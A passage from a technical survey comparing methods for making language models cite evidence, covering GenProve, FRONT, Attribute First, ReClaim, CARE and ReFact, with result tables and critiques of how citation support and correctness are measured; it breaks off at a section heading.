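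The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 12,540 answers whose tags GPT-4o had proposed and people had checked. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for similarity to a reference answer and for matching its tags. For example, the reference tag might list two source sentences, while the model's tag lists one of them with the right relation and another that isn't in the reference. Half of the model's entries are then correct and half of the expected entries are present, so the tag's F1 score is 50%. An entry with the right sentence but the wrong relation earns nothing.

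GenProve's average tag F1 was 51.2%, compared with 32.5% for the original Qwen3 8B, 42.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9% for GPT-5. This measure exaggerates the gap between GenProve and GPT-5 because it is based on agreement with one set of tags, not on whether the cited sentences support the claim. A model that finds equally good evidence elsewhere therefore loses credit. Human raters gave GPT-5's tags 3.17 out of 5, not far below GenProve's 3.83.

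| Version of GenProve | Tag F1 | Overall quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.2% | 3.14 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 2.62 |
| Without the reward for tags | 24.7% | 2.20 |
| Without the reward for similar text | 60.3% | 2.71 |

In the ablations, the model learned to write the tags almost entirely from fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning added less than one percentage point to tag F1, although it raised the overall quality score, which a language model assigned to the answers and tags together. The model lost much of what it had learned about the tags when they were left out of the reward. Rewarding only the tags made them match the reference better than in the full system, but the text of the answers got worse.

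GenProve does much better when scored only on whether it names the right documents, with an F1 of 92.4%. The paper's comparison with older methods is not reliable, because its figures for ALCE's prompts are identical to the ones Gao and colleagues published for ChatGPT on ASQA, which came from an entailment model and not from matching document numbers. Precision and recall are also swapped in two of the three cases.

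Human raters' scores for GenProve's tags varied widely with the kind of claim, from 4.16 out of 5 for quotations to 2.57 for compressions and 1.94 for inferences. A quotation can be traced to its source by their shared wording, but an inference drawn from several sentences may resemble none of them. Some tags pointed to a sentence that was on the right topic but lacked the evidence, and others were missing. In some outputs, the model wrote its tags too late, so they were not next to the sentences they were meant to support.

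## Choosing all the quotations before writing the answer

In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) train a single model, FRONT, to list its quotations and then answer. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) also chooses quotations first, but splits the process into separate steps that an existing model can carry out without extra training.

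### Training one model to quote and then answer

Huang and colleagues built FRONT from Llama 2, an open model, in its versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model receives a question and five retrieved passages. It writes a marker that opens the quotations, then the quotations themselves, each with the number of its passage. A second marker opens the answer, whose sentences cite passages from that list. For the bridge question, with letters instead of numbers, the output would look like this:

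- Quotations: (A) "Jack Lang opened the bridge on 19 March 1932." (B) "The two halves of the arch met in August 1930."
- Answer: The bridge opened in March 1932 (A). The halves of its arch had met in August 1930 (B).

The model does all of this in one run, with the five passages in its context throughout, so it can still take a fact from a passage it didn't quote.

The training examples came mostly from ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues took 11,725 questions that people had typed into Google, found five relevant web passages for each, and had ChatGPT write an answer with citations. They discarded uninformative answers, then used a classifier trained on human ratings to give each statement 1 point if its citation fully supported it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. They discarded any answer averaging less than 0.8. An answer with three fully supported statements and one partly supported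 statement averages 0.875, so it is kept. If one of the three has no support, the average drops to 0.625 and the answer is discarded. About 8,100 answers remained.

These answers had citations but no quotations, so ChatGPT went back to the cited passages and extracted the text that supported each statement. FRONT therefore learns to quote before it answers, even though ChatGPT chose the quotations in its training examples after the answers were written. Those quotations fit their answers unusually well, but when FRONT gets a new question, it has no finished answer to guide its choice.

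After this first stage, the model's answers sometimes didn't match its own quotations. The second stage tries to fix that with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Both texts in a pair start with the same quotations. One continues with ChatGPT's answer, and the other with an answer from the original Llama 2 7B, which is usually worse. In an invented pair for the bridge question, both texts would quote passages A and B, but the better one would then say that the bridge opened in 1932 and the worse one that it opened in 1930.

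Let x be the question and passages, g the shared quotations, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ the probability under the first-stage model. DPO increases this margin:

M = log [P(g, y⁺ | x) ÷ P₀(g, y⁺ | x)] − log [P(g, y⁻ | x) ÷ P₀(g, y⁻ | x)]

by minimizing the loss −log σ(βM), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how closely the model has to stick to its first-stage version. By the chain rule, P(g, y | x) = P(g | x) × P(y | g, x). The two texts share the same g, so the terms for the quotations cancel:

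M = log [P(y⁺ | g, x) ÷ P₀(y⁺ | g, x)] − log [P(y⁻ | g, x) ÷ P₀(y⁻ | g, x)]

The second stage therefore directly trains only the step from quotations to answer. The choice of quotations can still change, because the same weights produce the quotations and the answer, but the loss does not reward choosing better quotations.

### How much each stage adds

Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the first on the same answers without the quotations, so it is an ordinary claim-first model. The scores are citation F1, and the last two rows break down the total gain.

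| Version | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quotations | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| Quotations first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
| Quotations first, then preference training | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |
| Share of gain from adding quotations | 23% | 32% | 35% |
| Share of gain from preference training | 77% | 68% | 65% |

Adding quotations helped on all three question sets, but preference training accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement. The pattern was much the same for the 13-billion-parameter model, where quotations contributed 25% of the gain on ASQA, 33% on ELI5 and 12% (only 0.2 points) on QAMPARI.

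Both stages add little compared with fine-tuning the model to cite at all. The original Llama 2 7B, prompted with a few examples, scored 17.6 on ASQA and 4.5 on ELI5. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these scores by 48 and 37 points, and putting quotations before the answer then added 1.8 and 5.0 points.

Even these smaller gains may not come from the order of writing. The quotation-first model had extra training material, because ChatGPT's quotations marked the parts of each passage that mattered. Huang and colleagues could have isolated the effect of order by comparing this model with one trained to write the same quotations after its answer, but they didn't train one.

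The preference stage has a similar gap, because no version received preference training without quotations. The worse answer in each pair came from a model that generally cites badly, so the training may have taught FRONT to cite better whether or not it quotes first. Citation quality fell gradually as the researchers raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, which kept the model closer to its first-stage version. This is some evidence that the link to the quotations matters, and the researchers take it as a sign that the first stage leaves answers and quotations inconsistent. But a model that just needed more training in citing would probably show the same trend.

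FRONT also generated its answers at a temperature of 0.2, so any effect of order could come from inconsistent probabilities or from favoring the most likely tokens.

Correctness changed little as citations improved. On ELI5, it rose from 9.6% to 10.0% with quotations, then fell to 9.2% with preference training. On ASQA, it fell from 40.3% to 39.0%, then rose to 40.8%. The full system's answers were 13% shorter than the claim-first model's on ASQA and 8% shorter on ELI5, so some of the rise in citation scores may come from leaving out claims that were hard to support.

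### Quotations from a stronger model

If quoting first helped mainly by providing a good set of evidence, better quotations should give better answers. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this on ELI5. They had ChatGPT extract the quotations, then trained a separate Llama 2 7B to answer using these quotations, the question and all the passages. This model did worse than the one that wrote its own quotations when both were compared before preference training.

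Poor quoting by ChatGPT is unlikely to be the reason. Human judges checked its quotations in 50 training examples and found 93% genuine, meaning that the words came from the passage named. They rated the quotations 4.08 out of 5 for helpfulness. FRONT's quotations on ELI5 scored slightly lower, at 92% and 3.96. ChatGPT had an easier task in those examples, though, because it was finding support for a finished answer.

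This may be because learning to select evidence also teaches a model to read the passages better, or because a model tends to quote the text it is already likely to use, so its answer follows more naturally. Neither explanation has been tested, and the result covers only one small model and one question set. It also differs from Elbakian and Carton's finding that GPT-4 answered more accurately when given evidence that people had selected. That evidence may have helped GPT-4 because it had not been trained to choose its own quotations.

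The judges also found that between 6% and 14% of FRONT's quotations, depending on the question set, were invented or came from a different passage than the one named. Such quotations can still shape the answer that follows.

### Selecting, grouping and writing

Attribute First adds a planning step between the quotations and the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues used it to answer questions and summarize groups of news articles about the same event. They ran it mainly on Gemini Pro, Google's model from December 2023, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

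First, the model copies out the relevant parts of the documents, about 100 words in total for a question or 200 for a summary. These parts, called spans, can be shorter than a sentence. A program looks for each span in the documents and drops any it can't find. (A fine-tuned version forces exact copying instead.)

Next, the program highlights the spans in the documents, and the model sorts them into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, in order. Grouping lets the model make claims that need two sources. If passages A and B are in the same group, the model can write that the bridge opened 19 months after the halves of its arch met.

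Finally, the model writes one sentence per group. If Cᵢ is the group for sentence sᵢ, it aims for the sentence that maximizes:

P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, Cᵢ)

The spans in the group automatically become the sentence's citation. To produce readable text, the model also needs the answer's earlier sentences in its prompt. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30% fitted better with what came before when the prompt included the earlier sentences, mostly because the model could refer back to people and things it had already introduced. Without the earlier sentences, one answer gave the length of the Ohio River twice.

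The formula does not show that the prompts include the text around the highlighted spans as well as the spans themselves. The prompts simply instruct the model to cover all of the highlighted material and nothing else.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tried a shorter variant, in which the model plans the groups, drafts a sentence for each and then polishes the result, all in one response. Human raters judged only this variant, because it had done best overall in the automatic tests.

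### What the human raters found

Raters compared Attribute First with ALCE's claim-first prompt, both using Gemini Pro. They judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence, and the researchers timed the raters.

| | Questions: ALCE | Questions: Attribute First | Summaries: ALCE | Summaries: Attribute First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
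| Seconds to check | 59 | 35 | 47 | 22 |
| Fluency (out of 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.5 | Not rated | Not rated |

Attribute First most clearly helps the person doing the checking, who reads a few phrases instead of whole documents. In question answering, its citations averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for ALCE. Checking became 41% faster for answers and 53% faster for summaries.

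The difference in length also gives ALCE an advantage in the support ratings, because a whole article is more likely than a few phrases to contain everything needed to support a sentence. The raw figures therefore understate Attribute First's relative performance, both in question answering, where it led, and in summarization, where it trailed.

Attribute First's lead in question answering may be even larger, because it left no sentences uncited, while ALCE left 26.9% of its sentences uncited. If the raters had counted those as unsupported, ALCE's score could not have exceeded about 73%, so the 87.6% probably covers only its cited sentences. Counting the uncited ones as failures would lower the score to roughly 64%.

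These tests were small, with 45 questions and 65 groups of articles, and the raters often disagreed. On a sample of 101 sentences, their agreement was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attribute First differs from ALCE's prompt in citation length and number of steps as well as in order, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these caused the difference.

The extra steps take time. The average times for the parts of the variant that the raters judged add up to 9.6 seconds per question, compared with 6.7 for ALCE. For summaries, the variant took about 50 seconds, compared with 9.

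### Details that leak in from nearby text

Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that the raters had found unsupported. About 42% of them had partial support, and the details missing from the highlighted spans were often in the same sentence as a span or the one next to it.

In one example, a summary states that "Obama's campaign finance report" shows he can still attract major cash. The source text shown with it refers only to "the president". The name is correct and a reader could find it nearby, but it isn't in the citation.

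Such leaks are expected when the surrounding text stays in the prompt. They are much less serious than inventions, because the document supports the claim and only the citation is too narrow. However, the other 58% of unsupported sentences didn't have even partial support from their spans. Widening the spans to full sentences would not fix many of the failures, since it raised this variant's automatic support score by only about two percentage points.

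*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, suggests why models go beyond the spans. The study broke answers and summaries into single facts and checked each fact against the spans, once as written and once with its context spelled out. For example, "Key issues included his views on presidential power" became a statement about Brett Kavanaugh's views. When the context was added, automatically measured support for Attribute First fell from 80.3% to 58.0% in summaries, but only from 88.0% to 83.9% in question answering.

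The researchers also checked 20 examples per task by hand. With context included, the spans supported only about 54% of facts in both tasks, whereas the full documents supported about 91% of facts in answers and summaries written without citations. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that Attribute First's spans often leave out who or what a statement is about. To write a sentence that makes sense alone, a model then has to get that information elsewhere, most obviously from the text around the span.

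This could help explain why Attribute First did worse on summaries than on answers. A question usually names its subject, whereas a summary has to introduce every person and event itself. The hand-checked sample doesn't show the same difference between the two tasks, but the margin of error for question answering was nearly 9 percentage points.

### Tests on newer models

Later studies have tried related methods on larger models, but none of those below compares putting the same quotations before the answer with putting them after it. The closest is *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which compares several prompts on four models. The largest is the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. One of the baselines asks for citations, which matters because Zeng and colleagues found that such a request can improve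 the claims even when the order stays the same.

The scores below measure how well the answer follows from the passages as a whole, averaged across two automatic checkers and three question sets.

| Prompt | What the model does | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Answers and cites | 74.6 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 60.5 |
| CP-Link | Selects sentences, then joins them with short transitions | 80.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
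| CP-Order | Selects sentences, then only reorders them | 91.0 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| CP-Refine | Drafts an answer, then revises it until it copies enough | 88.9 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 87.3 |

Selecting sentences first beat the citation prompt on every model. But CP-Refine, which starts with a draft answer, did almost as well as CP-Order and better than CP-Link on three of the four models. The improvement therefore seems to depend more on how much the model copies than on when it selects its evidence. CP-Order's high score is almost guaranteed, because an answer made entirely of source sentences can hardly contradict the source.

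Even the small amount of free writing in CP-Link hurts its results. The transitions are supposed to add no facts, but on the three larger models they lower scores by about 5 to 10 points compared with reordering alone. When another language model ranked the answers by how badly they distorted the source, CP-Link ranked worse than the ordinary citation prompt on both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. CP-Order avoids this problem, but its answers read less smoothly.

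Quoting first may help in another way when the source material is very long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had models recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new prompt that contained only the recitation and the question. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 4 percentage points on questions about large sets of documents. It raised the accuracy of the much smaller Mistral 7B from 35.5% to 66.7% on math problems with about 26,000 tokens of unrelated essays inserted.

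Most of that gain seems to come from the shorter prompt, since accuracy rose by only 5.6 points when there were no essays to remove. The study measured correct answers rather than supported claims, so it shows that a good quotation can replace a long document but not that citations improve. Du and colleagues also warn that the method depends on accurate recitation. Open models did worse on the document questions when they used the method, because they failed to find the right evidence.

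An ablation in *VeriCite* (2025) suggests that selecting evidence may matter less for citation quality than checking the statements that cite it. VeriCite writes an initial answer, selects supporting evidence separately, and combines statements from both into a final answer, using an entailment model to check the statements at both stages. Removing evidence selection mainly made the answers less correct and affected the citations less. The citations became much worse when the checks were removed, though correctness barely changed.

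Models from 2026 still have trouble choosing good quotations. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), the tested models reliably identified the right documents but were much worse at finding the exact text that supported an answer.

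## Alternating between a reference and a claim

FRONT and Attribute First choose all their evidence before they write the answer, whereas ReClaim chooses it one claim at a time. Xia and colleagues first posted the system in 2024 and published it in April 2025. Its output is a sequence of pairs:

r₁, c₁, r₂, c₂, …, rₙ, cₙ

Each reference r consists of one or more full sentences from the retrieved passages, and each claim c is a part of the answer based on that reference. The phrase "According to the citation" introduces every reference, and "We can know that" introduces every claim. The claims joined together form the answer.

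If q is the question and D the retrieved passages, the system alternates between two steps:

next reference: P(rᵢ | q, D, r₁, c₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁)

next claim: P(cᵢ | q, D, r₁, c₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Alternating could have two advantages over quoting everything first. The model can choose each reference based on what the answer already covers, and each claim comes directly after its own evidence instead of after a long list of quotations.

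Xia and colleagues tested three versions.

| Version | Models | What the claim writer has |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | An existing model, usually with three worked examples | Question, all passages, everything written so far |
| One fine-tuned model | Llama 3 8B | Question, all passages, everything written so far |
| Two fine-tuned models | Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 7B, trained once to select references and once to write claims | Earlier references and claims, and the new reference |

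In the two-model version, the second formula omits the question q and the passages D, so the model that writes the claims receives neither. Both fine-tuned versions also force every reference to match the source exactly.

### One question, step by step

An example in the paper's appendix follows the two-model version as it answers "Who has the highest goals in world football?"

1. The reference model receives the question and the passages. It selects a sentence stating that FIFA recognizes Pelé's 1,281 goals as the highest total by a professional. The sentence adds that a statistics foundation counts only 767 of them, which puts him third behind Josef Bican (805) and Romário (772).
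2. The claim model receives only that sentence and repeats it word for word as the first claim.
3. The reference model receives the question and passages again, along with the first pair. It selects a sentence in which the same foundation estimates that "he" scored at least 805 goals, which would make him the most prolific scorer of all time.
4. The claim model receives the first pair and the new reference, and repeats the new sentence word for word.

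In the finished answer, the second sentence follows one about Pelé, so "he" seems to mean Pelé, but the number is Bican's. Because the claim is identical to its reference, it should get full marks for support, even though it will mislead most readers. The claim model didn't have the passage that the sentence came from, so its only clue to who "he" was came from the matching number in the first reference. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar problem with Attribute First's short quotations.

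The paper's other examples also contain a lot of copying. In an answer about what happens to data when someone zips a file, two of the four claims repeat their references exactly, and another only joins two source sentences with "and". One of the copied sentences comes from a passage about MP3 files but doesn't mention them, so the answer refers to "psychoacoustic methods" with no explanation.

On average, the two-model version's claims were 83% as long as their references on ASQA, 72% on ELI5 and 69% on ExpertQA, so they condensed them only slightly. This makes high support scores easier to get, as with Long and colleagues' copying prompts.

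### Building the training examples

Xia and colleagues made their training data from two existing collections of questions and answers, WebGLM-QA and ELI5. They kept the WebGLM-QA answers, which a model had written from web passages. The ELI5 answers, which come from Reddit, often differ from anything a search retrieves, so the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, to write new ones from the top five passages.

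Llama 3.1 405B then divided each answer into clauses and looked for the smallest set of source sentences that supported each one. As with FRONT, the model learns to put the evidence first from examples whose answers were written before the evidence was found.

Next came a filter with two tests. Every sentence of every reference had to appear in the passages, and every claim had to follow from its reference with a probability of at least 0.8, according to the entailment model that later scored the system:

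p(rᵢ supports cᵢ) ≥ 0.8 for every i

The filter discarded an answer if any one of its claims failed. For example, it would discard an answer whose three claims had probabilities of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.74, even though the average is 0.88. FRONT's filter used an average instead. Xia and colleagues got worse results when they trained on the same number of unfiltered examples.

The final set has 13,223 examples. Some include distracting passages, which rank high in a keyword search but were scored as irrelevant by a more thorough ranking model. These examples train the language model to select useful sentences from imperfect search results.

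### The closest comparison to a test of order

The prompted version needs no special training, so it is the fairest comparison with ALCE's claim-first prompt. The table gives the support score and answer correctness.

| Model and prompt | Support: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA | Correctness: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ALCE | 54.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 | 55.2 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
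| Llama 3 8B, ALCE, best of four | 79.1 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 55.3 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ReClaim | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 50.7 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| ChatGPT, ALCE | 74.5 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 48.9 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT, ReClaim | 72.5 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 17.8 | 14.1 |

With Llama 3 8B, ReClaim's prompt raised support by 23 points on ASQA, 36 on ELI5 and 28 on ExpertQA. These are large gains for a change of prompt. (The results table lists the same model for both prompts, but the paper's text gives the baseline as Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer version.)

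The gains were much smaller with ChatGPT, at 11 points on ELI5 and 6 on ExpertQA, and support on ASQA fell by 2 points. If putting the reference first had a strong effect by itself, the gain should not disappear on one question set when the model changes. ALCE's prompt already worked fairly well with ChatGPT on ASQA, so ReClaim's prompt may have had less to improve.

Generating four answers with ALCE's prompt and keeping the best one did slightly better than ReClaim on ASQA, with higher correctness. On the other two datasets, ReClaim's answers were clearly better supported. Generating four answers takes about four times as much computation as generating one, but ReClaim also adds computation because the model has to write out its references.

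The order is only one of several differences between the two prompts. Another is that ALCE cites whole passages and ReClaim cites sentences. The longer citations should favor ALCE, as they did in the comparison with Attribute First. But a model that has just written out one or two sentences has much less text to restate.

The instructions differ too. Both prompts limit the model to the retrieved passages, but ReClaim's also requires each claim to use only the information in its own reference. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction like this could have a large effect whether the reference comes before or after the claim.

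The template also leaves no room for a claim without a reference. Under ALCE's prompt, 9% of sentences on ASQA, 3% on ELI5 and 16% on ExpertQA had no citation, and each of those counts as unsupported. Even if every one of them had been supportable, citing them would have closed less than 60% of the gap on any of the three sets. ReClaim's answers were also 16–30% shorter, and leaving out difficult claims tends to raise support and lower correctness. (The paper doesn't name the model behind the figures for length and missing citations, so they may not match the Llama comparison exactly.)

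Another difference inflates ReClaim's score. The entailment model compares each claim with the reference as ReClaim wrote it, and roughly a quarter of the prompted version's references don't match the source exactly. A claim can therefore get full marks by following from a quotation that ReClaim altered or made up.

A cleaner test, which Xia and colleagues didn't run, would keep ReClaim's template and sentence-length references but put each claim before its reference. *Verifiable by Construction* tested only the claim-first order, using models from 2025 and 2026 that wrote each claim as a complete sentence and then attached a short quotation. Eleven of the fourteen models attached an exact quotation to at least 90% of their claims, but the quotations fully supported only 33% (Kimi K3) to 78% (GPT-5 mini) of claims.

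Most of the remaining claims had partial support. For example, *Verifiable by Construction* counts nearly 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims as at least partly supported. So the typical fault was a claim with more detail than its quotation. Writing the quotation first might prevent this, because the model could limit the claim to what it had just quoted, but the study doesn't test that order.

A stronger model doesn't always get higher support scores with ReClaim's prompt. With the same number of worked examples, GPT-4o scored 77.4 on ASQA, 70.2 on ELI5 and 68.0 on ExpertQA. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 8 points higher on ELI5 and 12 points higher on ExpertQA. But GPT-4o's answers were more correct on all three datasets. It may have condensed and combined its sources more, which improves the answers but leads the entailment model to reject more claims.

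### What two fine-tuned models achieve, and at what cost

The two-model version has the highest support scores in the paper's main comparison, with 92.1 on ASQA, 89.9 on ELI5 and 90.1 on ExpertQA. Hiding the passages from the claim writer seems to matter a lot, because the single fine-tuned model scored lower than even the prompted version.

The most informative comparison with a quote-first system is between the Llama 2 7B versions of ReClaim and FRONT, since both start from the same model.

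| Llama 2 7B | Support: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA | Correctness: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 72.2 | 64.0 | 73.6 | 56.5 | 18.1 | 14.7 |
| ReClaim, two models | 89.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 55.0 | 17.6 | 12.7 |

ReClaim scores 13 to 22 points higher in support and at most 2 points lower in correctness. Both systems write the reference before the claim, so that order can't explain the gap. Besides alternating, ReClaim hides the passages, copies its references exactly and uses different training data. Any of these four differences could be responsible.

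Xia and colleagues report that correctness was only 6.0% lower for the Llama 3 8B version than for ALCE's prompt on ChatGPT. That figure is based on the average of the raw scores across the three datasets, so a gain on ASQA partly offsets losses on the other two. Correctness was 16% lower on ELI5 (17.8 against 21.3) and 32% lower on ExpertQA (14.0 against 20.5).

Llama 3 8B achieved the highest correctness on ExpertQA, 25.4, when it answered from memory, although the sources that the system added afterwards supported only 11.2% of its sentences. Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, because ExpertQA's reference answers are language models' answers that experts revised. Xia and colleagues also found that more faithful systems generally gave less correct answers. They suggest that one reason is that a system that keeps to its references can't use correct information that the search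 failed to find.

Generating the references also slows down the two-model version, because its full output is 2.2 times as long as the answer alone on ASQA and 2.4 times as long on ELI5 and ExpertQA. But readers have less to check, since the cited text is only 15–25% as long as ALCE's. Xia and colleagues expect this to save readers time, as shorter citations did for Slobodkin and colleagues' raters, but they didn't measure how long checking took.

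### When the search results are worse

The main scores on ASQA and ELI5 come from favorable conditions, because each question came with five passages that ALCE's creators had picked from the top 100 search results as the best evidence. For ExpertQA, a ranking model chose the five passages. In another test, Xia and colleagues gave the two-model version the top five search results without further selection.

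| Question set | Correctness: selected passages | Correctness: top five results | Support: selected passages | Support: top five results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 53.5 | 40.0 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| ELI5 | 17.8 | 6.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| ExpertQA | 14.0 | 12.2 | 90.1 | 87.2 |

Correctness fell by a quarter on ASQA and by nearly two-thirds on ELI5, while support hardly changed. The support score doesn't depend on whether a claim answers the question. If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, the system can still select a sentence from them and restate it accurately.

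Poor search results didn't lead the system to make things up, which is good news for anyone who mainly wants to avoid unsupported statements. But a high support score doesn't mean the question has been answered. Giving the system ten search results instead of five raised correctness only slightly, to 40.8 on ASQA and 8.0 on ELI5.

The test doesn't show that alternating keeps support steady, because the paper doesn't report how the claim-first prompts performed with the same search results. The restricted context or the close copying could have the same effect.

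### Claims that need several sources

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that ReClaim is weak when an answer has to combine several sources. A reference can contain more than one sentence, but neither the training data nor the generation method specifically encourages combining them.

For example, to conclude that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened 19 months after the halves of its arch met, ReClaim would have to select the sentences from passages A and B together. If it has already used them for separate claims, the claim writer still has both dates and could work out the difference. But the template requires a new reference for each claim, and the support score measures only whether that new reference supports the comparison, so a correct conclusion could count as unsupported.

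*SAFE* (2026), a system for questions that take several steps of reasoning, avoids this problem by using two kinds of step. An attribution step states one fact from one passage and has to name the passage. A logical step makes one comparison, calculation or inference using only the earlier steps, and can't take anything new from the passages. For the bridge, this would give:

- According to passage A, the bridge opened in March 1932. (Attribution)
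- According to passage B, the halves of the arch met in August 1930. (Attribution)
- The bridge opened 19 months after the halves met. (Logical)

The conclusion needs no citation of its own, because a reader can trace it to two statements that have them.

### Alternating inside the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and two later systems alternate between references and claims in that reasoning. The final answer is usually short, so studies of these systems mostly measure whether it is right instead of whether each claim has support.

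*Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARE, which trains a model to quote from the source as it reasons. The researchers started with HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage. Annotators had marked the relevant sentences in those passages. One model wrote reasoning for each question, and they kept it only if the answer was right. A second model then worked the marked sentences into the reasoning.

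After fine-tuning on 7,739 of these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × retrieval

The retrieval term rewards the model for including quotations that all appear in the source. It doesn't check whether they are relevant.

CARE raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four sets of questions from 44.5 to 59.8, and Qwen2.5 14B's from 51.6 to 61.6. The score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. An ablation with Qwen2.5 7B suggests that quoting accounts for a small part of the improvement. The full method gained 10.1 points across those four sets and a fifth. Reinforcement learning without the retrieval reward contributed 5.6 of those points, and adding the reward contributed 1.9. The 1.9 points may understate the value of quoting, since the model had already learned to quote during fine-tuning.

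CARE helped newer models much less. *REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3 models, which already reason at length before they answer. On a similar group of questions, CARE raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 56.0 to 56.2 and lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 53.0 to 52.3. Much of CARE's original gain may therefore have come from teaching older models to reason at all.

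Jin and colleagues' own system, ReFact, quotes more selectively. Gemini 3.1 wrote the training examples, with instructions to put a quotation before every claim that the source could support. The quotation can be a single name or part of a paragraph, and the sentence containing it has to continue with the conclusion. One example asks which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. ReFact quotes a sentence saying that Mills was born in Deptford and concludes that this is his birthplace. It then quotes another saying that Deptford is on the south bank of the Thames, and answers "River Thames". The original Qwen3 model found the same facts but kept considering other possibilities and answered "Deptford Creek".

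ReFact raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score to 58.4, with reasoning 44% shorter than CARE's. It quoted an average of 7 facts per question, compared with CARE's 25, and its choices agreed better with the sentences annotators had marked.

When search results are poor, ReClaim's claims can match their references without answering the question. ReFact addresses this weakness during reinforcement learning by giving a higher reward if a separate model can answer the question from the quotations alone. When Jin and colleagues added only a reward for accurate quotations to those for correct answers and format, the average score fell from 57.5 to 56.5. Also rewarding quotations that were sufficient to answer the question raised it to 58.4. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model needs to learn which evidence to choose as well as how to copy it.

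Both systems also made models less likely to answer from memory. Jin and colleagues gave models passages with altered facts and counted how often the models still gave the original answer. The original 8-billion-parameter model did so on 15.8–22.3% of questions, depending on the question type, compared with 12.8–19.4% with CARE and 11.7–18.2% with ReFact. The main ablations in both papers change the training and rewards but always put quotations before conclusions, so they can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of learning to quote.

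*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* also tested ReClaim on newer models. With Qwen3 8B, ReClaim's quotations matched the marked evidence fairly well, scoring 58.2 on ASQA and 44.0 on a set of biomedical questions. With Gemma 3 12B, they scored only 42.2 and 10.3. But the paper describes ReClaim as writing each claim before its evidence, the reverse of Xia and colleagues' design, so these results may not apply to their original method.

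## Separate models and what the claim writer can see

The fine-tuned version of ReClaim that uses two models has support scores 20 to 24 points higher than the fine-tuned version that uses one. Both versions write each reference before its claim and copy every reference exactly from the source, so neither the order nor the exact copying can explain the gap.

| Llama 3 8B | Support: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA | Correctness: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
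|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| Two fine-tuned models | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 53.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 |

Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to how the second model writes claims. It never receives the retrieved passages and is trained only to turn references into claims. This explanation is plausible, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

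### What each model has to work from

The reference model works from the question q, the retrieved passages D and all the earlier output, as in the other versions of ReClaim. The claim model lacks q and D, so its probability is:

P(cᵢ | r₁, c₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

The question and passages can therefore influence a claim only through the references that the first model selects.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and the model relied on that document to write it. Restricting what the claim model can see doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the model can still draw on its training or on earlier references while citing only the new one.

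Hiding the question also has a drawback. In the football example, the question is only who has the most goals, but the claim model could not see it and repeated all four goal totals from the first reference. The model's training examples also pair references with a claim and omit the question. This may be one reason why ReClaim's claims stay so close to their references.

*WebWeaver* (2025) describes a system that applies the same mechanism to long research reports. One component gathers evidence and links it to the sections of an outline. Another then writes the report section by section, fetching only the evidence linked to the current section.

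### Three changes at once

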